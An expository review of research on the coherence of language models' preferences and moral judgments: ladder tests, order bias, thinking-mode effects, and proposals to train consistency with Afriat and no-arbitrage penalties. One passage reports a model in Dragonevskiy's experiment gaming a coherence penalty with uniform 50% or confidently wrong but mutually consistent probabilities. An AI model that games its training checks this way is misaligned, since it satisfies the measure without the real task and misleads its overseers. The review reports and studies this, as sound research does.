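Ajayi and colleagues argue that finding a utility function for a fixed set of choices proves little. They tested whether models that choose A over B also choose an improved A over B. For this they took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, giving seven versions including the original.

One seven-step ladder is built from the outcome that a human is happy for ten minutes. At the first step, the person feels a faint flicker of contentment for ten minutes. At step six they feel as happy as they have ever been, and at step seven they feel happier than ever before. The researchers compared every step with 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times each, reversing the order of the options in half of the trials. They checked whether the share of trials in which the model picked the ladder outcome ever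 fell from one step to the next. This gave 3,000 seven-point curves per model, one for each pairing of the 100 ladders with the 30 alternatives.

One alternative was saving an alligator from death. Ajayi and colleagues report that GLM-4.5's probability of choosing the happiness over the alligator fell from step three to step four and again from step six to step seven, so its curve failed.

On average across 16 model configurations, only 59.5% of curves never fell. When asked to compare two steps of the same ladder directly, the models picked the better step 97.3% of the time. They could therefore recognise the better outcome, but their choices against a third outcome did not always reflect this.

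Coherence didn't rise steadily with model size. With thinking off, the share of curves that never fell was 25.3% for GPT-5.4 Nano (the smallest of three related OpenAI models), 54.1% for Mini and 41.3% for the standard model. Llama 3.1 8B, a much older and smaller model, scored 60.0%, slightly above standard GPT-5.4 with thinking on. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distilling a small model from a large one might make the small model's values more coherent, but they did not test this.

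These results conflict less with the earlier ones than they seem to, because a curve fails if it falls at even one of its six steps. If a fall were equally likely at each step and independent of the others, a pass rate of 59.5% would imply falls at only about 8% of steps (0.917⁶ ≈ 0.595).

A fall in the curve also doesn't have to produce a cycle. If a model chooses the happiness over the alligator 95% of the time at one step and 90% at the next, the model fails the ladder test, but it still usually chooses the happiness both times. Its usual choices form a cycle only if the rate drops from above 50% to below it. The ladder test therefore catches much smaller inconsistencies than counting cycles does.

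Some falls may come from the wording of the ladders. The researchers had another model, GPT-5.5, judge whether each step changed only the intended property. Of the 146 original ladders, nine clearly passed, 22 clearly failed, and 115 were inconclusive. They kept inconclusive ladders that passed their other checks, so at least 91 of the final 100 were inconclusive. For example, the top step of the happiness ladder mentions involuntary laughter and tears, which a reader might not find entirely appealing. However, models nearly always ranked the steps in the intended order when comparing them directly, so unclear wording is unlikely to explain all the falls.

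### Flat curves also pass

A curve passes if it never falls, even if it stays flat. A model that always answers "A" would pick the ladder outcome in 50% of trials at all seven steps, giving it a main score of 100%. The direct comparisons would reveal this, because the model would pick the better step only half the time.

Claude Opus 4.6 has the highest score, but flatness affects its results. Ajayi and colleagues note that its average curves are notably flat. With thinking on, 80.1% of its curves never fall, while only 58.0% show a statistically clear upward trend, the lowest share of any model in the study. At least 22.1% of its curves therefore pass because they never fall, even though they don't clearly rise.

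A flat curve can be reasonable. For example, a sensible chooser will save a thousand children rather than give anyone ten minutes of happiness, however intense. Opus can distinguish between steps, since it picked the better one in 98.2% of direct comparisons. But we can't tell from its high score how often it strongly preferred one side and how often it failed to account for the change in the ladder outcome.

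A further test confirms that the ladders affect models' choices. The researchers fitted a formula that predicts a choice from the step on the ladder and the alternative on offer. On choices not used to fit it, the formula scored 0.918 on average, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When they shuffled the steps, the average fell to 0.664. Opus had the highest shuffled score of any model, about 0.76, which suggests that its choices depended unusually heavily on the alternative.

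The base version of GLM-4.5 has the lowest score in the study, 10.1%, compared with 79.5% for the finished model with thinking off. The researchers scored the two differently, so this gap doesn't by itself show that later training greatly improves coherence. For the base model, they used the probabilities it gave to "A" and "B" instead of collecting its replies. If its probability of choosing the ladder outcome slips from 52% to 51% between two steps, the curve falls. A finished model that always gives its more likely reply would answer the same way at both steps, so the same slip would not affect its curve.

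The base model's other results suggest that many of its falls were small. A clear upward trend appears in 87.4% of its curves, and a curve that only rises or only falls fits its results about as well as it fits any other model's in the study. An appendix describes the base model's trend as going in the wrong direction, which is hard to reconcile with the 87.4% figure. The base model may well be less coherent than the finished one, but the two scores can't show by how much.

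### What thinking changed

Ajayi and colleagues tested six models, both with thinking turned off and with it turned on. The table shows the percentage of curves that never fell and the percentage that had a clear upward trend.

| Model | Never falls, thinking off | Never falls, thinking on | Clear rise, thinking off | Clear rise, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 | 86.1 | 76.8 |
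| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 | 82.3 | 70.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 | 77.2 | 66.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 | 63.5 | 58.0 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9 | 74.0 | 89.6 | 74.3 |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5 | 70.7 | 79.1 | 75.8 |

Thinking raised the main score a lot for the three GPT models and slightly for Opus and Nemotron, but lowered it for GLM-4.5. The share of curves with a clear rise fell for all six models, so thinking may have raised some scores by making curves flatter.

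Flatter curves don't fully explain Nano's gains. With thinking on, 58.2% of its curves never fall and 23.2% lack a clear rise, so at least 35.0% must both rise clearly and never fall. With thinking off, at most 25.3% could do both. The same calculation doesn't establish an improvement for Mini or the standard model. At least 44.3% of Mini's curves do both with thinking on, but as many as 54.1% could with thinking off. The two models' gains may still be real, but the published totals can't rule out flatter curves as the cause.

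The change of prompt may have affected the scores too. The researchers also limited the GPT models to 150 or 200 tokens with thinking on, compared with 3,000 for the other models. Some GPT answers may have been cut off, and the researchers excluded any reply without a readable choice. It's unclear whether this raised or lowered the GPT scores.

Nano's improvement still suggests that thinking does more than help a model multiply payoffs by probabilities, because the ladders contain little to calculate. By design, their outcomes differ in quality, such as how intense the happiness is, instead of in a number. Thinking may also help by letting a model consider both outcomes before it commits to a letter.

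Thinking raised scores much more on some subjects than on others. For standard GPT-5.4, the score rose from 56% to 90% on life and species, but only from 7% to 10% on religion. For Mini, it rose from 58% to 86% on global politics, but only from 29% to 36% on personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that people disagree more about religion and freedom, so models learn conflicting values from what people write, and that reasoning can bring out a consistent ranking only where the model already has one.

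This explanation is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The study has only one ladder about religion and three about personal freedom, so a single awkwardly written outcome could produce the whole result for religion. The explanation also fits poorly with the comparison between models, since Nano was the least coherent of the six with thinking off and gained the most.

### Choices between similar options

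*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* looks more closely at how models choose between two nearly equal options. It tests 12 models by having them choose between investment portfolios without reasoning first. In a typical question, one portfolio has an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation (a measure of risk) of 10%, while the other has an expected return of 12% and a standard deviation of 20%. The model replies with a single letter.

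The models' choices were highly transitive after correction for the order of the options. When a model's first two choices implied a third, it made the implied choice at least 85.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored lowest, and four models scored 100%.

The same models did badly when both options were the same portfolio. A model without an order bias should give "A" and "B" equal probability, but several models put nearly all of it on one letter. Adding a third portfolio, worse than both others, also changed how strongly models preferred one of the original two. For Gemma 4, the average score on this test corresponded to a fifteen-fold change in the odds.

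These biases had little effect on easy choices. The researchers swapped the order of two portfolios and counted how often seven openly available models chose the same position both times. This happened in none of 1,260 cases when one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk, in 14% of cases when a higher return came with more risk, and in 42% when the two portfolios were about equally attractive. This supports Mazeika and colleagues' view that answering "A" in both orders often indicates a near-tie. A test made up of easy choices will therefore miss most of the bias.

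Asking models to reason first increased the order bias in all four models tested. The bias can be expressed as the extra return an option would need to make up for being in the less favoured position. For Llama 3.1 8B, this rose from about 4.5 percentage points without reasoning to 14.4 with it. The increase was from 3.9 to 6.4 for Ministral 3 8B, from 2.9 to 8.2 for Gemma 2 9B, and from 1.0 to 1.9 for Qwen3-8B, which also switched to favouring the other position. Qwen's figures are less reliable because its bias varied a lot with the choice of questions.

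In Ge and colleagues' experiments on gambles, by contrast, the order of the options hardly affected the leading reasoning models. Written reasoning may reduce order bias only in models trained extensively in reasoning, or only in larger models. These four models had between eight and nine billion weights, and the results don't distinguish between these explanations. But they do show that adding written reasoning isn't enough to make a model's choices more consistent.

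A test of older models found similar results on transitivity. In *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) collected 60,000 choices between gambles from ten Llama 2 and Llama 3 models. The gambles came from earlier experiments on people, and included a 7/24 chance of $5.00 and an 8/24 chance of $4.75. Someone might choose the higher payoff when the odds are this close, but choose the better odds when comparing the first gamble with an 11/24 chance of $4.00. Choosing this way can create a cycle of preferences.

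The researchers compared two transitive explanations of the choices with a third that allows any pattern. The first requires a model's majority choices to be transitive. The second allows the model's ranking to change, like that of Jim's adviser, as long as it is always transitive. In only 11 of 600 tests did the evidence substantially favour the explanation that allows any pattern. Seven of the 11 came from Llama 3 8B Instruct, and none came from a base model.

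This result doesn't show that assistant training made preferences less coherent, because the test readily passes a base model that has no preferences. Song and colleagues combined the answers from both orders, so a base model that always picked the first gamble would appear evenly split on every pair and pass, as would a person who chose by tossing a coin. The ladder study, by contrast, counts even a tiny dip in a base model's probabilities as a failure. Neither method can measure how much coherence a model gains after pretraining.

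### Do these preferences affect what models do?

Consistent preferences would matter more if they also predicted how a model behaves. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Their preferences therefore carried over from choosing a lettered option to answering in their own words, but these answers are still only statements about what a model would do.

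A 2026 experiment tested whether a model's preferences affect the quality of its work. The researchers first used paired choices to find out which outcomes each of seven recent models preferred. They then had the models write essays, grant proposal summaries and technical incident reports, and translate passages from Chinese. The prompt presented the task as a competition in which a good result would bring about a particular outcome, taken from either the top or the bottom third of that model's preferences. A panel of three other models compared the results.

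No model did reliably better work on any task for an outcome it preferred. Larger differences in utility didn't improve the work either, and the prospect of saving 1,000 human lives produced no improvement over a prompt that mentioned no outcome. The models were capable of better work, because telling them to make the greatest possible effort improved the results on all four tasks. Of 59 measured features of the writing, such as length and vocabulary, 88% shifted in the direction the judges favoured when the models were told to make this effort. Only 53% did so for preferred outcomes, about what chance would produce.

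The models may have realised that the stakes were imaginary, but their written reasoning showed few signs of suspicion. And outcomes that they had probably learned to treat as harmful, such as funding for biological weapons, did make their work worse in the same kind of prompt. The researchers conclude that preferences found through paired choices don't motivate models as desires motivate people, and that troubling preferences are therefore unlikely to be a safety concern.

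The second conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. Developers train models to do good work on any acceptable request, much as a good translator works carefully even on subjects she cares less about. A model's preferences might therefore have little effect on its effort but still affect its decisions. For example, an AI system that has to divide a charity's budget makes choices much like those in the preference tests, but the experiment included no such tasks.

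In this experiment, letting the models reason before they wrote didn't make them work harder for the outcomes they said they preferred. Reasoning may still affect how consistent their stated preferences are.

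## Do reasoning models give more consistent moral judgments?

Thinking before answering seems to make little difference to how consistent a reasoning model's moral verdicts are. Recent models already give the same verdict on most reworded cases, but reasoning models still change many verdicts when the question's format changes. The studies below compare finished models, or the same model with thinking on and off, but none compares a model's moral verdicts before and after training in mathematics.

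### Thinking on and off

Madur (2026) made the most direct comparison in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, putting 100 moral scenarios to five reasoning models with thinking mode on and off. The scenarios included trolley problems, harmless taboos and current disputes such as predictive policing. Each model judged each scenario three times in each mode, and Madur took the majority verdict.

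Turning thinking on changed the verdict in 1% of scenarios for both Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 9% for Qwen3.5-397B. Some of these changes may be due to chance, because a model's three answers in the same mode differed on up to seven of the 100 scenarios.

A changed verdict could make a model either more or less consistent. To measure consistency, Madur wrote ten scenarios in two wordings, and ten others in three versions that varied a detail about a person, such as race, age or religion. The table shows how many of the ten got the same verdict in every version, and the average length of each model's thinking in tokens.

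| Model | Rewording, off | Rewording, on | Different people, off | Different people, on | Thinking tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 33 |
| GPT-5.5 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 9 | 84 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 532 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 10 | 9 | 7 | 9 | 912 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 10 | 10 | 8 | 9 | 2,639 |

Without thinking, the five models were consistent under rewording in 90% to 100% of pairs. Thinking lowered the total from 48 of 50 pairs to 46, but raised consistency across different people from 41 of 50 to 45. The abstract says three models became more consistent across different people. The main results mention only DeepSeek and GPT-5.5, but a later passage also gives Qwen's figures, so three seems to be right.

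But the improvement amounts to two scenarios for DeepSeek and one each for GPT-5.5 and Qwen. Madur considers thinking mode a defensible default where fairness matters, but four results are weak evidence for that. Some of the details Madur varied, such as a person's criminal record, might also be morally relevant in some cases.

The models also varied widely in how much they thought. Claude averaged 33 tokens, about a sentence or two, while Qwen averaged 80 times as many. Gemini's "off" setting still allowed a little thinking. More thinking didn't always lead to more changed verdicts. Gemini did about six times as much thinking as GPT-5.5 but changed far fewer verdicts.

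Thinking seemed to make the models agree more on the 21 scenarios where they had disagreed with thinking off. The average number of agreeing pairs of models rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of ten. However, Madur chose these scenarios for that disagreement, and if some of it was chance, a second round of answers would show more agreement even without thinking. Chance could also explain why one model dissented on four of the 79 scenarios that had been unanimous.

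### The same dispute in a different format

Models already judge Madur's scenarios so consistently that thinking can improve little, but they are much less consistent about everyday disputes. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested models on 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In one post, a man questions his girlfriend's decision to drink tea with caffeine, because caffeine often makes her anxious. The models had to blame the narrator, the other person, both or neither, or decline to give a verdict.

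Small edits to a post, such as changing the weather, flipped 7.5% of the verdicts of four conversational models. About as many verdicts changed when the models judged the same post again without edits. Retelling the story in the third person flipped 27.3%.

Asking the models to explain before giving a verdict, rather than after, also changed 22.8% of verdicts on unedited posts. Moving the same instructions into the system prompt, a message that developers place before the user's, changed 22.5%. Explaining first is a simple form of reasoning before answering, and it made the models more likely to blame both people or neither. But this doesn't show which order gave more consistent verdicts.

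Four reasoning models, including DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, flipped 19.4% of their verdicts in a similar test. The conversational models flipped between 22% and 28%, depending on which two formats the researchers compared. This small gap is weak evidence that reasoning helped, because both the models and the texts differed. The figures for the conversational models come from 100 unedited posts, while most of the 1,200 texts given to the reasoning models were edited versions.

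The reasoning models often checked or reconsidered their first impression, but this didn't reliably lead them to the same verdict in every format. When they did so in all three formats, their verdicts agreed 37.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% when they did so in none. Hard cases probably explain both the checking and the disagreement, since different models tended to reconsider the same posts.

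### Ranking moral wrongs

Another way to test consistency is to see whether a model can rank wrongful acts from worst to mildest. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) showed five models two acts at a time and asked which was morally worse. One act was a woman swerving her car to run over a squirrel, and another was a coach's wife sponsoring a bake sale for her husband's rival team. The acts came in six groups, each with seven acts, one for each kind of wrong, such as physical harm, unfairness or disloyalty.

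Each group gives 21 pairs. Six groups, two orders of presentation and five models gave 60 sets of choices. The researchers read each choice from the probabilities the model gave the replies "1" and "2" before it wrote anything, so the models couldn't reason first. The study provides a baseline for models that don't reason before answering, but doesn't test whether reasoning helps.

In 36 of the 60 sets, a single ranking matched the model's more likely choice in every pair. The model also made all of those choices with a probability of at least 90% in only 8 sets. The researchers then tested whether a ranking that changes from one occasion to the next, like that of Jim's adviser, could explain the choices, and found that it could in only 13 sets.

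Only 5,040 of the 2,097,152 possible patterns of choices across 21 pairs, or 0.24%, fit a ranking. A model that chose at random would almost never pass, so passing 36 out of 60 tests shows a good deal of structure. GPT-5.2 did best, with a single ranking in 10 of its 12 sets. A model can also fail because its ranking changes, even if its choices contain no cycle.

The effect of presentation order is harder to justify. In 26 of 30 cases, reversing the order of the two acts in every pair changed the ranking or the cycles that prevented a ranking. Grok 4.1 Fast ranked running over a squirrel the worst of seven acts in one order and the second-mildest in the other. Order also affects philosophers' moral judgments, so this weakness isn't unique to models.

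An order bias can create a ranking. Suppose a researcher lists seven acts and, in every pair, shows the act higher on the list first. A model that always answers "1" will appear to rank the acts in the order of the list, and reversing the pairs will reverse its ranking. Grok's two rankings are nearly the reverse of each other, so this bias may account for some of the 36 passes.

### How averaging can create a ranking

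Researchers often average a model's answers over different questions and presentation orders before looking for a ranking. The averaged answers can produce a ranking that none of the original sets of answers produces. In this invented example, each figure is the probability that a model judges the first-named act to be worse.

| Comparison | One order | Reversed order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
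| Cruelty over cheating | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| Cheating over disloyalty | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| Cruelty over disloyalty | 40% | 90% | 65% |

In one order, the model usually judges cruelty worse than cheating, cheating worse than disloyalty, and disloyalty worse than cruelty. In the reversed order, it usually makes the opposite judgment about each pair. Yet the averages fit a ranking with cruelty worst and disloyalty mildest. They also pass the test for a changing ranking, because 0.65 + 0.65 − 1 = 0.30, which is less than 0.65.

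Similarly, when Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models now had a single ranking, and their choices also passed the test for a changing ranking. Gemini 2.5 Flash's averaged choices passed this second test, although its choices had failed it in all 12 individual sets. The averaged rankings matched none of the rankings in the individual sets.

Wasson and colleagues call this averaged structure illusory, and it is a poor guide to how a model will judge a particular pair in a particular order. But the four models' averaged rankings were almost the same, with physical harm worst and disloyalty mildest, which suggests that the models share some real tendency. They may simply be responding to how serious the acts are, since people rated the physical harm as worse than the disloyalty in all six groups.

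The same caution applies to the fitted rankings of outcomes in *Utility Engineering*, which also pool answers from both orders.

### Contradictions within one ethical theory

A model might also contradict itself because it judges one case by its consequences and the next by a rule. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, tried to rule out this explanation by looking for contradictions within one ethical theory at a time. They used deontology, which judges acts by rules and duties; utilitarianism, which judges them by their effects on well-being; and virtue ethics, which judges them by the character they express.

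The researchers wrote four situations. In one, a dying woman with dementia keeps asking for her husband, who died five years ago, and her child tells her he is at the grocery store. For each theory, they asked three questions about each situation. They translated the answers into logical statements with help from an AI system, and checked each pair of answers for contradictions.

Their abstract reports contradiction rates of up to 78%, which is the rate for the dementia case under deontology, where 7 of 9 pairs conflicted. Across all the situations and theories, 19 of 108 pairs conflicted, or about 18%. GPT-OSS-20B, the only reasoning model of the three, had conflicts in 5 of its 36 pairs, compared with 4 for Mistral 7B, a smaller conversational model, and 10 for Llama 3.1 8B. The reasoning model had no clear advantage in these results.

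Even 18% is probably too high, because the questions in a set weren't equivalent. One question was whether lying to the mother, described as a violation of the duty to tell the truth, was morally correct. Another was whether telling her the truth, described as rigid adherence to a rule, was morally correct. A model could answer yes to one and no to the other without contradicting itself.

Some of the conflicts also don't look like contradictions. In one of Llama's answers, the right choice depends on motivations and consequences, and in another it depends on weighing honesty against protecting the mother from harm. Nokhiz and colleagues treat these answers as inconsistent, but most people could accept both.

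### When a verdict should change

A model can be morally consistent and still change its verdict when a morally relevant fact changes. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) modified dilemmas in which someone could break a moral rule to help others. They spelled out the consequences, described suffering more vividly, or replaced strangers with people close to the person deciding. For example, someone might have to smuggle illegal medicine for their own child instead of for a stranger.

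Nearly all 22 models became more willing to break the rule, typically by 5 to 15 percentage points. The researchers ran the main experiment with thinking turned off, then repeated it with thinking on for GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-8B. The table shows the average shifts in percentage points, along with the average shift among 132 people who judged 20 of the scenarios.

| Added detail | GPT-5.1, off | GPT-5.1, on | Qwen3-8B, off | Qwen3-8B, on | People |
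|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequences | 5.3 | 6.2 | 17.5 | 11.6 | 8.3 |
| Suffering | 3.7 | 3.1 | 6.8 | 6.3 | 10.5 |
| Relationship | 4.7 | 3.3 | 6.1 | 5.1 | 12.2 |

Thinking made little difference, except that Qwen responded less to consequences. That is an improvement if a reader could already see that breaking the rule would save lives, because saying so explicitly shouldn't change the verdict much, but it could be a mistake if the extra sentence gives a new reason to break the rule. People's judgments shifted too, and many would defend doing more for one's own child than for a stranger.

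Judgments can also look contradictory when they aren't. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* by Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), two patients need the same kidney, and one has damaged their health through behavior such as heavy drinking. Models held this patient about as responsible for the behavior as people did. But 67.6% of people would give the kidney to the other patient, while most models nearly always chose to decide at random.

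Hosseini and colleagues tested seven models with thinking on and off. Thinking made five of them hold the patient more responsible for their illness, but the models still overwhelmingly chose between patients at random. These judgments are consistent, because the models also rated it unfair to decide on the basis of past behaviour, and one can blame a patient for their illness while believing they have an equal claim to treatment. The models' values differ from most people's, and thinking didn't bring their decisions closer to the ones most people make.

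The models in this study treated some relevant facts differently from some irrelevant ones, as a consistent judge should. Whether the patient drank, smoked, took drugs or ate badly made little difference to their answers, but they assigned much less responsibility if the patient had no way of knowing about the risk. That fact barely affected people's answers.

### Uniform answers

A model can also seem consistent because it says much the same thing about every problem. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) collected more than 600 answers from 13 models to six classic dilemmas, such as whether to steal food or break a promise. Other models sorted the justifications into psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. The first stage is about avoiding punishment, the fourth about following society's rules, and the last about universal principles.

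The top two stages accounted for 86% of the models' justifications, compared with about 20% of people's. The average stage hardly varied between dilemmas, from 5.28 for stealing food to 5.61 for the trolley problem. Every justification from Qwen3-235B Thinking, a reasoning model, was at stage 6, the highest. Asking models to reason step by step raised the average from 5.20 to 5.48, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

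Kasat and colleagues report a consistency score above 0.90 for every model and conclude that the models aren't really reasoning about the dilemmas. But the method in their appendix compares the models with one another across the dilemmas, so it gives a single score for the whole group rather than one per model. That score can be high just because some models always score higher than others. The narrow range of averages is better evidence that the justifications were alike.

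Judgments can rest on the same kind of justification and still reach different verdicts. A judge who appeals to human dignity in every case might excuse a starving man who steals bread but convict an employer who steals wages, because the facts differ.

Identical verdicts are more worrying because a model may reach them by ignoring morally relevant differences. Suppose Anna reads her sister's diary out of curiosity, while Ben reads his sister's because she is missing and the diary may reveal where she is. A model that condemns everyone who reads a diary will give the same verdict on both, however a researcher words the cases or changes the names. It will score perfectly for consistency but miss the most important difference between Anna and Ben, their reasons for reading. A good test therefore needs pairs of cases that deserve different verdicts as well as pairs that deserve the same one.

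Kasat and colleagues also checked whether the models' choices matched their justifications. The mismatch was smallest in DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-235B Thinking, which the researchers take as a sign that reasoning training reduces it. But GPT-OSS-120B, which OpenAI also trained to reason, had one of the largest mismatches. Differences in size or other training could explain the pattern just as well.

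### Why is the effect smaller than with gambles?

Thinking has a much clearer effect on judgments about gambles than on moral judgments. With gambles, a higher reasoning setting cut contradictions between choices and prices from 48% to 31%. In Madur's two tests of moral consistency, the five models were inconsistent in 11 of 100 comparisons with thinking off and 9 with it on. The tests measure different things, so the sizes of the effects aren't strictly comparable.

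One possible explanation is that Madur's models had few inconsistencies left to remove. This can't be the whole explanation, because reasoning models still flipped about a fifth of their verdicts on the Reddit posts when the format changed.

Randomness may explain more of the difference. Thinking can make choices between gambles more consistent partly by making them less random, but many models' moral verdicts are already stable when the prompt stays the same. GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict three times in a row on 96.1% of the Reddit posts, yet it changed 39% of its verdicts when the instructions moved to the system prompt. Reducing randomness would hardly help with a systematic effect like this.

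The lack of anything to calculate probably matters too. In the dispute about tea, a model has to weigh the girlfriend's independence against her health, and it may do so differently each time. But calculation can't be the whole explanation, because thinking also helped GPT-5.4 Nano with outcomes that left little to calculate. None of these studies compares the effect of thinking on moral questions with and without numbers.

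Finally, all five of Madur's models had reasoning training, which could have made their answers more consistent even with thinking turned off. The Reddit study gives some reason to doubt this, because conversational models were already unaffected by small edits. A better test would use the pairs of wrongful acts from Wasson and colleagues, where models have plenty of room to improve. It would give the pairs to sibling models such as Olmo 3 Think and Instruct, in both orders, with and without written reasoning.

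## Can consistency be trained directly, and would more of it be an improvement?

Developers could reward consistency directly instead of hoping that training in mathematics produces it as a side effect. Andrews proposes a way to do this without an answer key. A program generates a batch of choice problems, the model answers them, and the program computes a penalty based on how badly the answers conflict. A developer could report the penalty as a test score or subtract it from the reward during training.

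### A contradiction at the grocer's

The program can test the model's preferences by giving it a budget and prices and having it choose what to buy. Suppose the model has $20 to buy food for a household, and rice costs $2 a kilogram and beans cost $1. It buys 9 kilograms of rice and 2 of beans. In a separate conversation, it has $12 and both foods cost $1 a kilogram. It buys 3 kilograms of rice and 9 of beans.

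At the earlier prices, the basket of mostly beans would have cost 3 × $2 + 9 × $1 = $15. The model could have afforded it with $5 to spare, but chose the basket of mostly rice. At the later prices, the rice basket would have cost $11 out of a budget of $12, but the model chose the bean basket. If more food is better than less, no utility function can explain both purchases. The economist Sydney Afriat proved that a set of purchases could have come from a single utility function exactly when it contains no contradiction like this one, either between two baskets or through a longer chain of them.

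The penalty is 1 minus Afriat's index, which economists use to score how consistent people's choices are. Here the contradiction disappears once both budgets shrink to just under 11/12 of their size, so the index is about 0.917 and the penalty is about 0.083.

The model would have avoided the penalty by buying 9 kilograms of rice and 3 of beans the second time, because that basket would have cost $21 at the earlier prices. Spending everything on beans both times would also have avoided the penalty, so the penalty removes contradictions without steering the model toward a sensible diet.

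For beliefs, the penalty is the largest profit that a Dutch book guarantees per dollar staked. The 60–60 forecast about rain has a penalty of 10 cents. Another penalty covers beliefs and preferences together. The model divides money among assets that each pay out in one situation, such as rain or sunshine, and the program checks whether one set of probabilities and one utility function could explain all the purchases. This check assumes that the chooser doesn't enjoy risk, so it might penalise someone who does, even if their choices are consistent.

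Andrews suggests describing each problem in several ways, so that training also penalizes a model for changing its answer when the wording changes. But simple shopping problems may leave little to correct. He cites a 2023 study by Chen and colleagues in which GPT-3.5, now a very old model, averaged more than 0.997 on Afriat's index. Those problems had only two goods and few budgets, and he expects harder ones to reveal more contradictions.

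His paper is a proposal and includes no training runs. Nobody seems to have trained a language model with the shopping or asset penalty since. In the nearest attempt, *GARP-EFM* (2026), Aguiar and Kashaev took a model that forecasts series of numbers and trained it on invented shopping histories without contradictions. According to Andrews, this made it substantially better at predicting what consumers choose. But that model learned to predict other people's choices, whereas the proposal is to make a model's own choices consistent. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that no study had even run the shopping test on models produced by several newer kinds of preference training.

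### Training against a bookmaker

In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) tested a penalty on inconsistent beliefs in a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained to answer factual questions. In some runs, training also penalized the model whenever a bookmaker could profit from its probabilities by betting on a claim and its negation, or on the same claim in Russian and in English.

In about half of the early runs, the model avoided the penalty with answers that were perfectly coherent but useless. It gave every claim a probability of 50%, or gave extreme probabilities that agreed with one another but not with the facts. Dragonevskiy then added a Brier penalty on claims whose truth was known, and ran the training ten times with both penalties and ten times with neither. The gaps in the table are in percentage points.

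| Measure | Before training | Facts only | Facts and both penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median gap between 100% and the total for a claim and its negation | 47 | 56 | 0.3 |
| Average gap between the Russian and English probabilities | 19 | 23 | 8 |
| Right answers on new facts | 55% | 83% | 85% |

The penalties made the model far more coherent without making it less accurate. The Brier penalty alone reduced the gap for negations to about 24 points but didn't improve consistency between the two languages, so some of the improvement came from the bookmaker penalty.

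Training with both penalties also made the model more coherent on a kind of question that the bookmaker had never exploited. If one person is older than a second, who is older than a third, the model's probabilities should reflect that the first is older than the third. Errors of this kind were small to begin with, allowing a guaranteed profit of 0.4 cents per dollar. Training on facts alone taught the model more right answers but made it less coherent here, raising that profit to 2 cents, while training with both penalties lowered it to 0.15 cents.

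The benefits were less reliable in a larger model with 7 billion weights. Its negation errors disappeared, but in one of four runs its accuracy on the factual questions fell to 51%, close to guessing. The larger model was also nearly certain of most answers before this training, which makes probabilities look coherent even when many are wrong. All these tests concern beliefs, so they don't show whether the method would work for preferences.

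### Training a judge of summaries

An earlier experiment did train preferences, though only about which of two summaries is better. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning with Logic*, started with people's comparisons and reversed 10% of them to imitate careless mistakes. They then ranked each document's summaries by wins and losses and wrote out every comparison the ranking implied, in both orders. This removed all the contradictions and doubled the amount of data.

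They trained Llama 3 8B by supervised fine-tuning on the faulty comparisons, on the cleaned ones, and on the cleaned ones plus negated versions of the same questions. The table shows the results, as percentages, on new examples from the same collection.

| Training | Agrees with people | No cycle among five summaries | Same verdict in both orders | Consistent when the question is negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
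| None | 64.3 | 81.1 | 70.2 | 63.8 |
| Faulty comparisons | 70.3 | 91.9 | 88.4 | 61.0 |
| Cleaned comparisons | 70.1 | 95.4 | 91.2 | 60.8 |
| Cleaned and negated comparisons | 69.7 | 95.2 | 90.5 | 87.9 |

Most of the improvement in transitivity and order came from training on the task, even with contradictory data. Cleaning the data added a few points. The model also improved on summaries it hadn't seen, but it didn't improve on negated questions until the researchers trained on those too. A model could learn a nearly perfect ranking of summaries and still give conflicting answers when asked the opposite question.

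Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose scoring groups of related answers together instead of scoring each answer by itself. For example, a model would lose reward if it changed its answer to a mathematics problem after the user mentioned a mistaken guess. They suggest that training on many such relations between answers might make a model more consistent in general, much as training on varied instructions teaches models to follow new ones.

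That is a reasonable hope, but the paper doesn't test it, and narrower experiments give it mixed support. Dragonevskiy found some transfer to a rule left out of training, but Liu and colleagues found no transfer to negation. The models that Yamin and colleagues trained to act on their own probabilities still often failed when the costs appeared in an unfamiliar form. None of these experiments trained a model on a wide range of consistency rules and then tested its moral verdicts.

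### Repairing answers and replacing values

A developer can also correct a model's answers afterwards without changing the model. Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper (2025), cited by Andrews, showed that a trader could exploit models' incoherent probabilities and circular preferences, and reduced the problem by processing the models' outputs. For example, a program might take forecasts of 60% for rain and 60% for no rain and change both to 50%. Because the model doesn't change, the correction doesn't carry over to the next question, and the program has to identify which answers are related.

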